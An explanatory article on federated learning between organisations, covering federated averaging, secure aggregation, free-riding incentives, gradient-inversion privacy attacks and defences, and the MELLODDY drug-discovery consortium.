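# Federated learning between organisations: sharing data through model updates, free-riding and incentives to contribute

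## Training on other organisations' data through model updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several parties, without moving the data. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them and returns an improved model to everyone. The name dates from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* by McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), which focused on mobile phones. Hospitals, banks and drug companies have since adopted the method because each often holds too few records to train a good model alone and cannot simply give them to the others.

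The shortage of data at any one organisation is acute in cancer research. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of new cancer cases in the United States in 2025 at over 2 million, with only about a tenth of them in California, the state with the most. For a rare disease, there may be no single hospital that sees enough patients to build an accurate model. Pooling the records in one place, the traditional solution, requires a long series of data-sharing agreements, concentrates the costs of storage and computing, and means that a single breach would expose the patients of every contributing hospital.

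Four American cancer centres, Dana-Farber, Fred Hutch, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins, train models together as the Cancer AI Alliance. Dana-Farber puts their combined data at over 1 million patients. Fred Hutch (2026) describes an alliance project on cancer that has spread to the bones. Up to half of all patients with metastatic cancer develop these tumours, far too many to treat every one with early radiation, so the researcher Clemens Grassberger is building a model to identify the patients at highest risk. He will settle the model's structure using Fred Hutch's data, then send the model to the other centres. Each centre will train it on roughly 70% of its records and test it on the other 30%. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Launch Projects Under the Cancer AI Alliance* (2025) describes another project, in which the centres study two rare subtypes of brain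 cancer and how patients fare on new drugs for them.

These four centres share a research aim. The arrangement is more delicate when the participants are competitors, or when one suspects that another is contributing very little. Participants exchange model updates and cannot see each other's records, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributes and to reward those who contribute a lot.

### Parameters, loss and gradients

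A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A toy model with one parameter, *w*, might predict the length of a patient's hospital stay in days by multiplying the number of tumours by *w*. If *w* is 2, the model predicts two days for a patient with one tumour, who might actually stay three.

The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. A common choice is the square of the error, averaged over all records. Here the error is 1, so the loss is also 1. Raising *w* to 2.1 would cut the error to 0.9 and the loss to 0.81. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. For this patient it is −2, so the loss falls as *w* rises. Training consists of repeatedly taking a small step against the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves *w* from 2 to 2.2.

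Real models differ from the toy example mainly in size. One of the small image-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues used had 1,663,370 parameters, so the hospital would send out a list of that many numbers as its gradient.

### One round

Training proceeds in rounds, under the direction of a coordinator, the party that runs the server. A round among organisations has four steps:

1. The coordinator sends the current model to every participant.
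2. Each participant trains the model on its own records.
3. Each participant sends back an update (a gradient, or the change in the parameters after local training) and states how many records it used.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, giving more weight to participants with more records, and applies the average to the model.

Then the next round begins with the new model. The rule in step 4 is federated averaging, or FedAvg, and the weighting has a precise justification. Let participant *k* hold *n<sub>k</sub>* of the *n* records, and let *F<sub>k</sub>(w)* be the average loss on its records. The average loss on all the records together is then

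$$f(w) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla f(w) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \nabla F_k(w).$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient. The second equation follows from the first because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. If each participant computes one gradient on its own data and the coordinator averages the gradients, weighted by record count, the result is exactly the gradient that one computer would compute from all the records.

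Suppose hospital A has 300 records and a gradient of −4 for some parameter, while hospital B has 100 records and a gradient of −8. With a step size of 0.1, A's update is +0.4 and B's is +0.8. The weighted average is (300 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.8) / 400 = +0.5. Training on the 400 pooled records would have moved the parameter by the same +0.5.

This exact method needs one exchange of messages for every step, and training can take many thousands of steps. McMahan and colleagues therefore let each participant take several steps before reporting back, and needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication. The equality then holds only approximately, because after the first local step A and B have different values of *w* and compute their later gradients for different models.

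Averaging separately trained models can miss the best shared model. Suppose hospitals A and B have equally many records. A's loss is w², which is lowest at w = 0, and B's is 3(w − 4)², which is lowest at w = 4 and rises three times as steeply on either side. The average of the two losses is lowest at w = 3, but if each hospital trains all the way to its own best value before reporting, the coordinator averages 0 and 4 and gets 2. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, call this pull towards each participant's own optimum client drift. They proved that it slows FedAvg when data are heterogeneous, meaning that their statistical make-up differs between participants, even if every participant takes part in every round and uses all its data at every step. Their own algorithm corrects each local step with an estimate of how far that participant's direction departs from the common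 one. In theory it should replace FedAvg, but *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization* (2026) notes that its performance in deep learning lags behind the theory and that FedAvg remains the preferred method.

Averaging also works better when everyone starts the round from the same model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. The average of the two networks was useless if they had started from different random parameters, but if they had started from the same ones, it did significantly better on the full set of digits than either network alone. The second result shows why the method is useful in practice, since a participant can gain from examples it has never seen.

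The average can be skewed because the hospitals report their own record counts, here 300 and 100. If B claims 300 records instead of 100, the average moves from +0.5 to +0.6 and the joint model shifts towards B's patients. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, using 100 participants, ten of whom the coordinator picked in each round. When one participant tripled its count, the joint model's accuracy on a standard set of small photographs fell by 2.58% under FedAvg and by 3.2% to 3.79% under three related methods. Their remedy is for the coordinator to estimate the true count from the update itself, using a correction factor computed by the participant's own software. The coordinator compares this factor with the values it expects, which makes lying harder, but it still cannot see the records.

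### Phones and organisations

McMahan and his colleagues at Google gave as examples the photos people take and the words they type, including passwords. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word has to be trained on real messages, which the people who wrote them would rather not upload. Federated learning across phones is now called cross-device, and federated learning among organisations is called cross-silo, after the separate "silos" in which companies keep their data.

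Cross-silo and cross-device federated learning use the same arithmetic but differ in most other ways. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical range of 2 to 100 participants for cross-silo training and up to ten billion devices for cross-device training. A phone probably joins the training of a given model only once, while it is charging on wi-fi, and 5% or more of the phones in a round are expected to drop out. The coordinator cannot address a particular phone by name. An organisation is almost always available, has a name, and can take part in every round.

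The small number of participants matters most for incentives. When millions of phones train a keyboard model, one phone makes no visible difference, and its owner neither negotiates over the model nor competes with the other owners. One hospital among four may hold a quarter of the data or more. If it contributes less than it could, the others get a noticeably worse model, and if they suspect it of holding back, they may do the same. However, organisations that know one another, unlike anonymous phone owners, can sign contracts with each other.

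Organisations may also hold different information about the same people, as a bank and a shop in the same town might. The simple averaging above does not apply to data split this way, so the parties train by exchanging intermediate results of the calculation.

### Secure aggregation

A model update can sometimes reveal the records it was computed from. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method for reducing that risk. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) starts from the fact that the coordinator never needs any individual update. It can compute the weighted average from two totals: the sum of the record counts, and the sum of the updates after each participant has multiplied its own by its record count.

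In the example of the two hospitals, A multiplies its update by its record count and gets 0.4 × 300 = 120, and B gets 0.8 × 100 = 80. A and B privately agree on a random number, say 7. A adds it and sends 127, and B subtracts it and sends 73. The coordinator adds the two and gets 200, the same total as without masking, because the 7s cancel. The hospitals mask their record counts in the same way with another random number, so the coordinator learns the total of 400 but not each hospital's count. It then divides 200 by 400 and gets the same average update as before, +0.5.

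A mask of 7 hides little, since 127 is close to 120. The real protocol draws masks from the whole range of possible values, and sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a masked number is equally likely to be any value in that range. Every pair of participants shares its own mask. Ten hospitals need only 45 masks, but ten thousand phones would need about 50 million, so later protocols have each phone share masks with only a few others (*DisAgg*, 2026). If B drops out after agreeing on the 7 with A, A's mask stays in the total and makes it wrong. Participants therefore give one another encrypted pieces of their secrets beforehand, so that those who remain can together reconstruct the missing mask. The 2016 protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the participants.

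The method hides only what the total does not reveal, so two participants can hide nothing from each other. If A contributes 120 and learns that the total is 200, it can work out that B contributed 80. With ten hospitals, the total reveals much less about each one, but the method also hides any hospital that contributes nothing. A masked record count of zero looks like any other masked number, and a coordinator who sees only totals cannot tell which participant sent it. Stronger privacy therefore makes contributions harder to check.

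### Free-riding

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can stop people who haven't paid from using it. Street lighting is the usual example. People tend to pay too little towards such goods voluntarily, because each can enjoy what the others pay for. A trained model meets the first condition because copying it costs almost nothing and takes nothing away from those who already have it. It meets the second only because the coordinator in a standard round sends everyone the same model. The coordinator could instead send some participants a worse model, or none.

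To contribute data, somebody has to run the laboratory test, follow up the patient or label the scan, and somebody has to put the results into a form that the other participants' software can use. Every participant benefits from the joint model, but each bears the cost of collecting its own records. A participant free-rides when it receives the benefit while contributing little or nothing. Avent and colleagues expected this problem to be sharpest among business competitors, who may fear that their data will help a rival that gives less and gets the same model. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects, some of whom raised the complaint that participants with less data gain more.

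Free-riding takes two forms. A participant may contribute too little real data, sometimes openly, as when it has 1,000 records, or could collect them, and brings only 100. Or it may pretend to contribute, for instance by fabricating an update instead of computing it from data. Better detection helps against pretence but not against honest under-contribution, because the participant with 100 records needs a reason to bring the other 900.

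A small contribution can still be valuable. A hospital with 100 patients who have a rare tumour may add more to the model than one with 1,000 ordinary cases. Ellrott and colleagues advise federated projects to look out for the reverse of free-riding, in which sites contribute rare cases but get back a model that performs badly on their own patients. A reward based only on the number of records would account for neither the value of rare cases nor the poor results these sites receive.

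Game theory can describe when free-riding happens. Suppose two hospitals must each decide whether to collect a set of records. Collecting a set costs a hospital 3 and improves the joint model by an amount worth 2 to each hospital. If both collect, each ends up with 4 − 3 = 1. If only one does, it loses 1 while the other gains 2. If neither does, both get 0. Whatever the other hospital decides, a hospital loses 1 by collecting, so neither collects, though both would be better off if both did. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. If a set of records were worth 4 to each hospital instead of 2, each would collect whatever the other did.

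An incentive mechanism is a published rule that sets what each participant receives or pays, based on what it contributes or reports. Its purpose is to make contributing the better choice. The reward can be money or model quality, with better versions of the model going to those who contribute more. Either way, the mechanism must satisfy individual rationality, the condition that no participant does worse by joining than by training alone. Suppose a hospital can reach 80% accuracy on its own data, but the rule would give it a joint model with 78% accuracy as a penalty for contributing little. The hospital will stay out, and the others will lose even the small contribution it would have made.

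## What model updates reveal about the data

When an organisation sends a gradient instead of a patient's record, the coordinator can, in the simplest case, recover the record by division. This is possible even though the gradient contains only numbers about the model's errors, with no names, ages or scans.

### Recovering a single record

Take a model that predicts the length of a hospital stay from the number of tumours and the patient's age:

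$$\text{stay} = w_1 \times \text{tumours} + w_2 \times \text{age} + b$$

The last parameter, *b*, is the bias, a constant that the model adds to every prediction. Suppose the model predicts that a 60-year-old with three tumours will stay five days, but the patient stays six. If the loss is the squared error, it changes at a rate of 2 × (5 − 6) = −2 as the prediction rises. Raising *b* raises the prediction by the same amount, so the gradient for *b* is −2. Raising *w*<sub>1</sub> by that amount raises the prediction three times as much, so its gradient is 3 × −2 = −6, and the gradient for *w*<sub>2</sub>, which multiplies the patient's age, is 60 × −2 = −120.

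The hospital sends the coordinator these three numbers, −2, −6 and −120. The coordinator divides −6 and −120 by −2 and gets 3 and 60, the patient's tumour count and age. It can then run the model on them, get a predicted stay of five days, and infer from the −2 that the patient actually stayed six.

The same division works on a fully connected layer, a part of a neural network in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a bias. If the layer computes $z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j + b_i$ and *L* is the loss, then

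$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_j = \frac{\partial L/\partial W_{ij}}{\partial L/\partial b_i}$$

for any output *i* whose bias gradient is not zero. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, proved that this recovers a network's input exactly if the network begins with fully connected layers, whatever comes after them. Most image networks begin with other kinds of layer. There the division yields only what reaches the first fully connected layer, which is a heavily processed version of the picture.

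Division no longer recovers a patient's record when the gradients are averaged over a batch. If a second patient is aged 40 with one tumour, and the prediction is two days too long, this patient's gradients are 4, 160 and 4, and the averages for the two patients are −1, 20 and 1. Dividing the first two averages by the third gives minus one tumour and an age of 20. Three averages are too few to determine both records, so many different pairs of patients would fit. A larger layer gives the coordinator more information, because each output mixes the two patients in different proportions.

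### Searching for data that fit the gradient

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, found a way to attack networks on which division fails. The coordinator already has the model, so it can compute the gradient that any record would produce. It starts with a dummy record of random numbers and a random label (the correct answer attached to the record, such as "cat"), computes their gradient, and measures how far this is from the gradient *g* that the participant sent. It then adjusts the dummy to shrink the distance, and repeats:

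$$(x^*, y^*) = \arg\min_{x,\,y}\ \lVert \nabla_w L(x, y) - g \rVert^2$$

A search for the record behind a shared gradient adjusts a dummy record while holding the model's parameters fixed, the reverse of ordinary training. If the dummy ends up producing nearly the same gradient, it is often nearly the same as the real record.

Zhu and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces, and recovered almost exact copies. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was below 0.03 on all four sets of images, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method. They also used the method on BERT, a language model, to recover sentences taken from a conference website. In one reconstruction, the words "annual conference" had appeared after 20 adjustments, and the sentence was almost complete after 30.

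*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) tested its attack under conditions that favoured the attacker. The networks had random, untrained parameters, and the researchers had altered the image network to make its gradients smoother. The attack worked on batches of at most eight images, at up to 64 × 64 pixels. When NeurIPS accepted the paper, the meta-reviewer doubted that the attack would work on batched gradients.

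Geiping and colleagues removed some of these conditions. A trained network makes small errors and so produces small gradients, but they reasoned that the direction of a gradient still carries information about the image. They therefore compared only the directions of the two gradients and added a preference for smooth images. Their method produced recognisable pictures on a trained network where the older method failed completely. It also worked on full-sized photographs and a trained 152-layer network, although the results varied considerably. Two pictures of fish came out clearly, but almost nothing of a black swan was visible.

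In one experiment, 100 small images were reconstructed from the average of their gradients. Most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few still showed the object clearly. This is a problem for a hospital, which cannot easily tell beforehand which patients' scans would be recognisable.

### Images under realistic training

Both experiments assumed an "honest-but-curious" coordinator, which follows the protocol but studies what it receives. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) kept that assumption in *SoK* and examined how well the attacks work when participants train as they would in practice.

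Federated averaging saves communication by having participants take several local training steps before sending an update, which also makes their data considerably harder to reconstruct. The coordinator receives the sum of several gradients, each computed at different parameter values. Du and colleagues reconstructed batches of four small photographs and scored how much the results differed visually from the originals. A score of 0 meant identical, and they counted anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. The score was 0.02 after one local step, 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. A participant with thousands of records would take far more than eight steps.

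Geiping and colleagues reported that even 100 local steps made no difference to image reconstruction. However, they were reconstructing a single image from an untrained network updated in very small steps, and their attacker knew the number of steps.

Du and colleagues also proved that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, some other batch produces the same gradient, so an attacker cannot tell from the gradient which batch was used. A batch of 64 colour images at 128 × 128 pixels, which they consider realistic, contains about 3.1 million numbers. The network that McMahan and colleagues used has only 1,663,370 parameters, too few to identify such a batch uniquely. In practice, the attacks failed on batches much smaller than this limit.

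Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tried to reconstruct training images from model updates under conditions that strongly favoured the attacker, with one image per update, one local step and a known label. The attack recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one of five modern image networks, Swin-T, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that picture to noise. Small design choices made a large difference. Images could be recovered from an older network, ResNet-18, when a step that rescales the numbers came before each main layer, but the network resisted the attack when the step came after.

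These results are reassuring for participants who train large modern networks on images, but Valadi and colleagues warn that medical imaging often uses small networks and low resolutions, similar to the set-ups they could attack successfully. They tested one target image per setting and excluded attackers who have trained an image generator on similar data. A hospital acting as coordinator might well have such data.

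A dishonest coordinator can recover training data much more effectively. For example, it could put a fully connected layer at the front of the model and recover records by division. Participants can look for such tampering, and *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes a detector that runs statistical checks on the model's parameters before local training begins. An organisation with its own engineers is better able to run such checks than a phone owner.

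### Text

Text leaks in a way that images do not, because a language model keeps a separate list of parameters for each word in its vocabulary. In that part of the model, a sentence produces gradients only for the words it contains. The update therefore shows which words a participant's text used, though not their order, as Zhu and colleagues noted.

Later work suggests that gradient inversion, the general name for these attacks, is a greater threat to language models than Du and colleagues judged in 2024, when they considered the threat limited. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) argues that researchers had underestimated the threat under practical conditions. The attack in *SOMP* (2026) recovers text from gradients averaged over several samples, and improves most on earlier attacks when the texts are long and the batches larger.

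Organisations often adapt a language model with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. *MineGrad* (2026) reports perfect or near-perfect recovery of text from LoRA gradients in a simulation with 100 users, even though these gradients cover few parameters. The models were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which are small by current standards.

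A failed attack is weak evidence of safety. Du and colleagues found that participants could defend themselves by compressing their gradients, with little loss of accuracy. But *TIGER* (2026) points out that many attacks on text fail under compression, noise or larger batches because of how they search, so their failure may understate the real risk. A consortium that relies on compression could be exposed if someone finds a better search method.

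### What secure aggregation and noise protect

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update inside a sum, so the records of ten hospitals look like one large batch to the coordinator. This makes it harder to reconstruct a record and to tell whose it is. But every participant receives the joint model after each round and can subtract the previous version to find the combined update. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack on language models in which a curious participant uses these combined updates to extract the other participants' training data.

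An attacker may also be able to extract training records from the finished model, or test whether a particular person's record was among them, which is called membership inference. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because it produces the same model as training without it. In *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit warns that federated learning does not stop personal information from leaking through the output, and suggests adding differential privacy.

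Differential privacy limits how much one record can change what anybody sees. Let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Here δ is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1 and a result has a 10% chance of occurring without a given patient's record, including the record raises that chance to at most about 11%, so an observer can infer little from the result about whether the patient was in the data. The bound holds against every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet.

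To limit what updates reveal about any one record, the training software first shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, then adds random noise in proportion to that length. Each further use of a record reveals a little more, so the participants set a privacy budget, which limits the total revealed over all rounds. The coordinator can add the noise after combining the updates, which protects the finished model but still lets the coordinator see the original updates. Alternatively, each hospital can add enough noise to protect its own update, so that it need not trust the coordinator, but this makes the total noise greater. *Private Computation Space* (2026), a federated learning system for farms, adds noise inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose operator cannot look inside and whose software outsiders can verify.

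Differential privacy for single records does not hide what many records have in common. A drug company could protect every compound in its library this way and still reveal that it works mainly on one class of compounds.

Noise also reduces accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues added enough noise to stop their attack, accuracy on a set of small photographs fell from 76.3% to 45.3%. With a tenth of that noise variance, accuracy fell only to 73.3%, but the attack still worked. They did not calibrate the noise to a formal privacy guarantee, so the figures illustrate the trade-off but not how much accuracy would be lost at a given ε.

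Noise harms the model less when more participants share it. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trains the language models in its phone keyboard. In one case each round combined updates from 6,500 phones, and the noise was 7.38 times the largest contribution one phone could make, so the ratio of participants to noise was about 880. If ten hospitals used the same noise to hide each hospital's whole contribution, the ratio would be 1.4 and the noise would swamp the update. Hiding single patients takes much less noise, since each accounts for only a small part of a hospital's update.

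Google's new system also uses trusted execution environments, to which phones upload their encrypted training data instead of gradients. Since all the data are available before training starts, the software can space out each phone's contributions and needs less noise. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, a model trained this way used a third of the privacy budget of its predecessor, and people typed as fast as before. However, the records leave the phone, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current secure hardware has known weaknesses. Hospitals that joined a federation to keep their records in-house may not want this trade-off.

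### Whether updates count as personal data

European data protection law applies to updates only if they are personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle such data, examined this question with the Spanish data protection agency in *TechDispatch Federated Learning* (2025). Under their test, what the participants exchange is personal data if anyone could use it to extract information about an individual in the training data.

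In its document on federated learning, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives no general answer on whether model updates reveal personal data. It says that reconstructing the data is difficult and in most cases may be impossible, but that participants should not assume updates or finished models are anonymous. The organisation responsible for the data has to assess its own system before training starts. If data can be extracted, the system needs safeguards such as secure aggregation or differential privacy. The EDPS presents the document as a factual description of the technology, not a policy position, so it does not settle the law.

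The experiments suggest that a case-by-case test is right, because the result can change with the batch size or the order of operations in a network. The test is expensive, however, because a hospital's lawyers cannot simply rely on another federation's assessment.

In a Swedish pilot that Valadi and colleagues describe, two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded in 2023 that the local models might contain sensitive information, which the other participant could potentially reconstruct, and the pilot did not continue. The providers used tables of patient data, while the most convincing attacks at the time were on images. Valadi and colleagues add that Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that participants assess the risks properly.

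### Leakage as a cost of contributing

The risk of a leak can discourage participants from contributing data. In the earlier example of two hospitals, collecting a set of records cost 3, and each hospital would collect if the set was worth 4 to it. Suppose contributing the records also brings a 10% chance of a leak that would cost the hospital 20 in fines and lost trust. The expected cost rises from 3 to 5, more than the records are worth, so neither hospital collects. A hospital that contributes nothing avoids this risk and still receives the joint model in a standard round.

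Geiping and colleagues observed that differential privacy and secure aggregation are costly enough to tempt companies into using only basic federated learning. A participant that chooses how much noise to add to its updates, however, will tend to add more than the others would like, because its own patients get all the extra privacy while every participant shares the loss of accuracy. If the noise is heavy enough, its update is worth little more to the others than no update at all, and under secure aggregation they cannot see whose update it was.

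## MELLODDY: ten drug companies, 2019–2022

In June 2019 ten competing drug companies began MELLODDY (Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery), a three-year project to train models on one another's laboratory results. The companies treat these results as trade secrets because most describe molecules that no patent protects yet. Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022) lists the ten as Amgen, Astellas, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, GSK, Servier, Janssen, Merck KGaA and Novartis. The project received public money through the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the European drug industry. Hugo Ceulemans of Janssen led the project, and Owkin, a French AI company, coordinated it and ran the central server.

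The models predict how a molecule will behave in a laboratory test, or assay. One assay might measure whether a molecule blocks a certain protein, and another how quickly liver cells break it down. A chemist with good predictions can avoid making molecules that would fail. *MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the companies' combined data included more than 2.6 billion data points on over 21 million molecules and 40,000 assays. A table of every molecule against every assay would have about 840 billion cells, so the data filled only about 0.3% of them.

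Most of the data also came from rougher auxiliary assays, such as quick screens at a single concentration. These data helped train the models but were not used to evaluate them. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues count about 100 million measurements from the main assays, which test a molecule at several concentrations, in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022).

The companies often study the same proteins but seldom test them in the same way, so results from different companies' assays are not directly comparable. MELLODDY therefore treated each assay as a separate prediction task and split the model in two.

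### A shared trunk and private heads

Each company first converts its molecules into fingerprints. A fingerprint is a row of about 32,000 zeros and ones that records which small arrangements of atoms a molecule contains. The lower part of the model, the trunk, turns the fingerprint into a shorter list of numbers, called a representation. The upper part, the head, turns the representation into a prediction for each of the company's assays. In the simplest version,

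$$h = \sigma(W_0 x), \qquad \hat{y}_k = W_k h,$$

where *x* is the fingerprint, *h* the representation and *ŷ<sub>k</sub>* the list of predictions for company *k*. All ten companies train the trunk's parameters, *W*<sub>0</sub>, together. Company *k* alone trains and sees *W<sub>k</sub>*, the parameters of its head. The fixed function σ lets the network learn patterns that weighted sums cannot capture.

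A shared trunk helps because different assays can depend on the same properties. How readily a molecule dissolves in fat, for instance, can affect both how the body absorbs it and how toxic it is. If the trunk learns to recognise fat-soluble molecules from one company's absorption tests, another company's toxicity predictions may improve.

Suppose the trunk gives a molecule a score of 2 for fat solubility. Company A's head multiplies the score by 5 and predicts a toxicity of 10, but the measured value is 7. If the loss is the squared error, it changes at a rate of 2 × (10 − 7) = 6 as the prediction rises. The gradient for the head's parameter is 6 × 2 = 12, and company A uses it straight away to adjust its head. The gradient for the score is 6 × 5 = 30. Ignoring σ, each trunk parameter that links the score to an arrangement of atoms in the molecule has a gradient of 30, and those for absent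 arrangements have a gradient of zero.

Company A sends only the trunk's gradients, which do not directly show the measured 7, the 5 in its head or what the assay was for. But in this example they show which arrangements of atoms the molecule contains, because only the parameters for those arrangements have nonzero gradients. Real updates are harder to read because they mix many molecules, but Oldenhof and colleagues report that an attacker who saw one company's update could tell with over 90% accuracy whether a given molecule was in that company's training data. A rival could use this to find out what the company was working on.

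MELLODDY therefore used secure aggregation, with an extra mask that all ten companies knew and the central server did not. The server could add up the updates but could not read even the total, and the companies removed the extra mask themselves. Exchanging gradients after every training step avoided the client drift that comes from averaging separately trained models. To reduce the overhead, each company sent gradients for the same random subset of the trunk's parameters.

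### What left each company

Each company had its own Amazon cloud account, which only its staff could access. Before loading data into the account, the company removed the chemical structures and assay names, and kept the key that linked each column of results to an assay.

| Item | Where it went |
|---|---|
| Chemical structures, assay names and targets | Stayed in the company's own systems |
| Fingerprints and test results | The company's own cloud account |
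| Private head and complete model | The company's own cloud account |
| Trunk gradients | The central server, in masked form; all companies received the total |
| Scores on test data | Visible to all participants, without company names |
| Training code | Shared with all participants |

A company could still use the total to test whether somebody in the consortium had worked on a particular molecule. It could not tell which company, as long as all ten took part in every step. If one left, the change in the total might reveal that it had worked on the molecule. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest dealing with this by contract, for example by letting companies join or leave only in groups. They rejected differential privacy because it reduced accuracy too much.

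The "ledger" in the project's name refers to record-keeping. A program called the orchestrator assigned the training tasks, enforced permissions and let participants verify that nobody had altered the code or other shared items. It could run on a central computer or on a distributed ledger, a record that participants keep jointly so that none of them can secretly change it. Such a record helps to establish who ran what, but it cannot establish whether a company's data were good or whether the company left out better data.

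An outside firm, Cirosec, audited the platform, and each company's security experts went through the findings and the code before all ten approved it. After that, every change to the code needed a review by at least three companies. In Owkin's *MELLODDY project hits its year one goal* (2020), the project coordinator Mathieu Galtier called the audits "an absolute prerequisite" and the main challenge of the first year.

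Because the companies had audited the software, Oldenhof and colleagues limited their privacy analysis to participants who follow the protocol and study what they receive. They added that a company that tampered with its training data could damage its own model more than its rivals' models. This is a reasonable argument against sabotage, but it does not cover a company that withholds half its data and trains honestly on the rest.

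### How much the models improved

The baseline was a model of the same type that each company trained only on its own data. The baseline and federated models then made predictions for molecules left out of training. This test is too easy if the training set contains molecules very similar to those in the test set, so similar molecules have to be kept together in one set or the other. This is difficult across ten companies because even the fact that two companies have similar molecules is confidential, as *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains. Each company therefore ran the same splitting software on its own molecules.

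Some models classified molecules as active or inactive. Their score, AUC-PR, rises towards 1 as a model finds more of the active molecules with fewer false alarms. Others predicted a measured value, and their score was R², the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions explain. The consortium reported improvement as the fraction of the distance to a perfect score that the federated model covered:

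$$\text{improvement} = \frac{\text{federated score} - \text{own score}}{1 - \text{own score}}.$$

The typical improvement was 4% for classification and 2% for measured values. These percentages are shares of the gap between a company's own score and a perfect score of 1, so the gains in the scores themselves were smaller. If a company's own model had an AUC-PR of 0.70, for example, a 4% improvement would raise it to 0.712. If its R² were 0.35, a 2% improvement would raise it to 0.363.

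Some companies improved much more than others. The largest improvements were 12.5% in AUC-PR and 4.8% in R², according to *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a cheminformatician whose former supervisor led the project. Oldenhof and colleagues report that all ten companies improved on every measure. Heyndrickx and colleagues write more cautiously that each company improved on its classification "or" regression models.

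The federated models could also make confident predictions for more kinds of molecules. The consortium measured this with conformal efficiency, roughly the share of molecules for which a model gives a single answer at a chosen error rate. This metric suits federated learning because it doesn't require measured results, and companies cannot see their rivals' results. *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022) reported a median increase of 5.5% in an interim test, and the increase for the final models was typically 10%. *Paper comment* points out that most of the additional confident predictions were that a molecule would be inactive. Such predictions help chemists discard candidates more than find them.

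The best results came in pharmacokinetics, which concerns how the body absorbs, distributes and breaks down a drug, and in standard panels of safety tests. Apheris' *Where ADMET models break, and why federation is the right fix*, by the former leader of AstraZeneca's part in MELLODDY, attributes this to many companies measuring similar things in these fields. On this account, how well a company's data fit with the others' matters more than how much data it has. Apheris sells federated learning to drug companies, but its explanation fits the pattern of results. Heyndrickx and colleagues found that adding data also kept improving the models, though by less and less.

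### Why the companies contributed

A company with no test results would have had little use for the trunk, because it could not have trained a head, and the trunk makes no predictions without one. In ordinary federated averaging, a participant receives a complete model, which works even if the participant contributed nothing.

The split does less to stop a company with plenty of data from holding some back. Suppose a company has 2 million molecules, about the MELLODDY average, and enters only half of them. The missing million is about a twentieth of the pool, so the trunk will be almost as good. When training ends, the company can keep the trunk as it is and privately train a new head on all 2 million. It gets nearly the full benefit while exposing only half its molecules to the risk of a leak.

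A company that holds back data loses influence on the trunk, which adapts to the results it is trained on. MELLODDY's default rule gave every data point equal weight, so a company that entered more data had more influence. The consortium also considered rules that gave the companies more equal influence, but found the default better for the model. A company with unusual assays has good reason to enter its data, because the trunk won't learn what those assays require from anyone else's. That reason is weaker in pharmacokinetics, where rivals run similar tests and the trunk will learn much the same from their data. Holding back was therefore probably most tempting there, although it was also the field where federated learning helped most.

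The platform also allowed a shared head for tests that several companies buy from the same contract laboratories. Only companies that contributed results for those tests would receive it, though a company could qualify with a small contribution.

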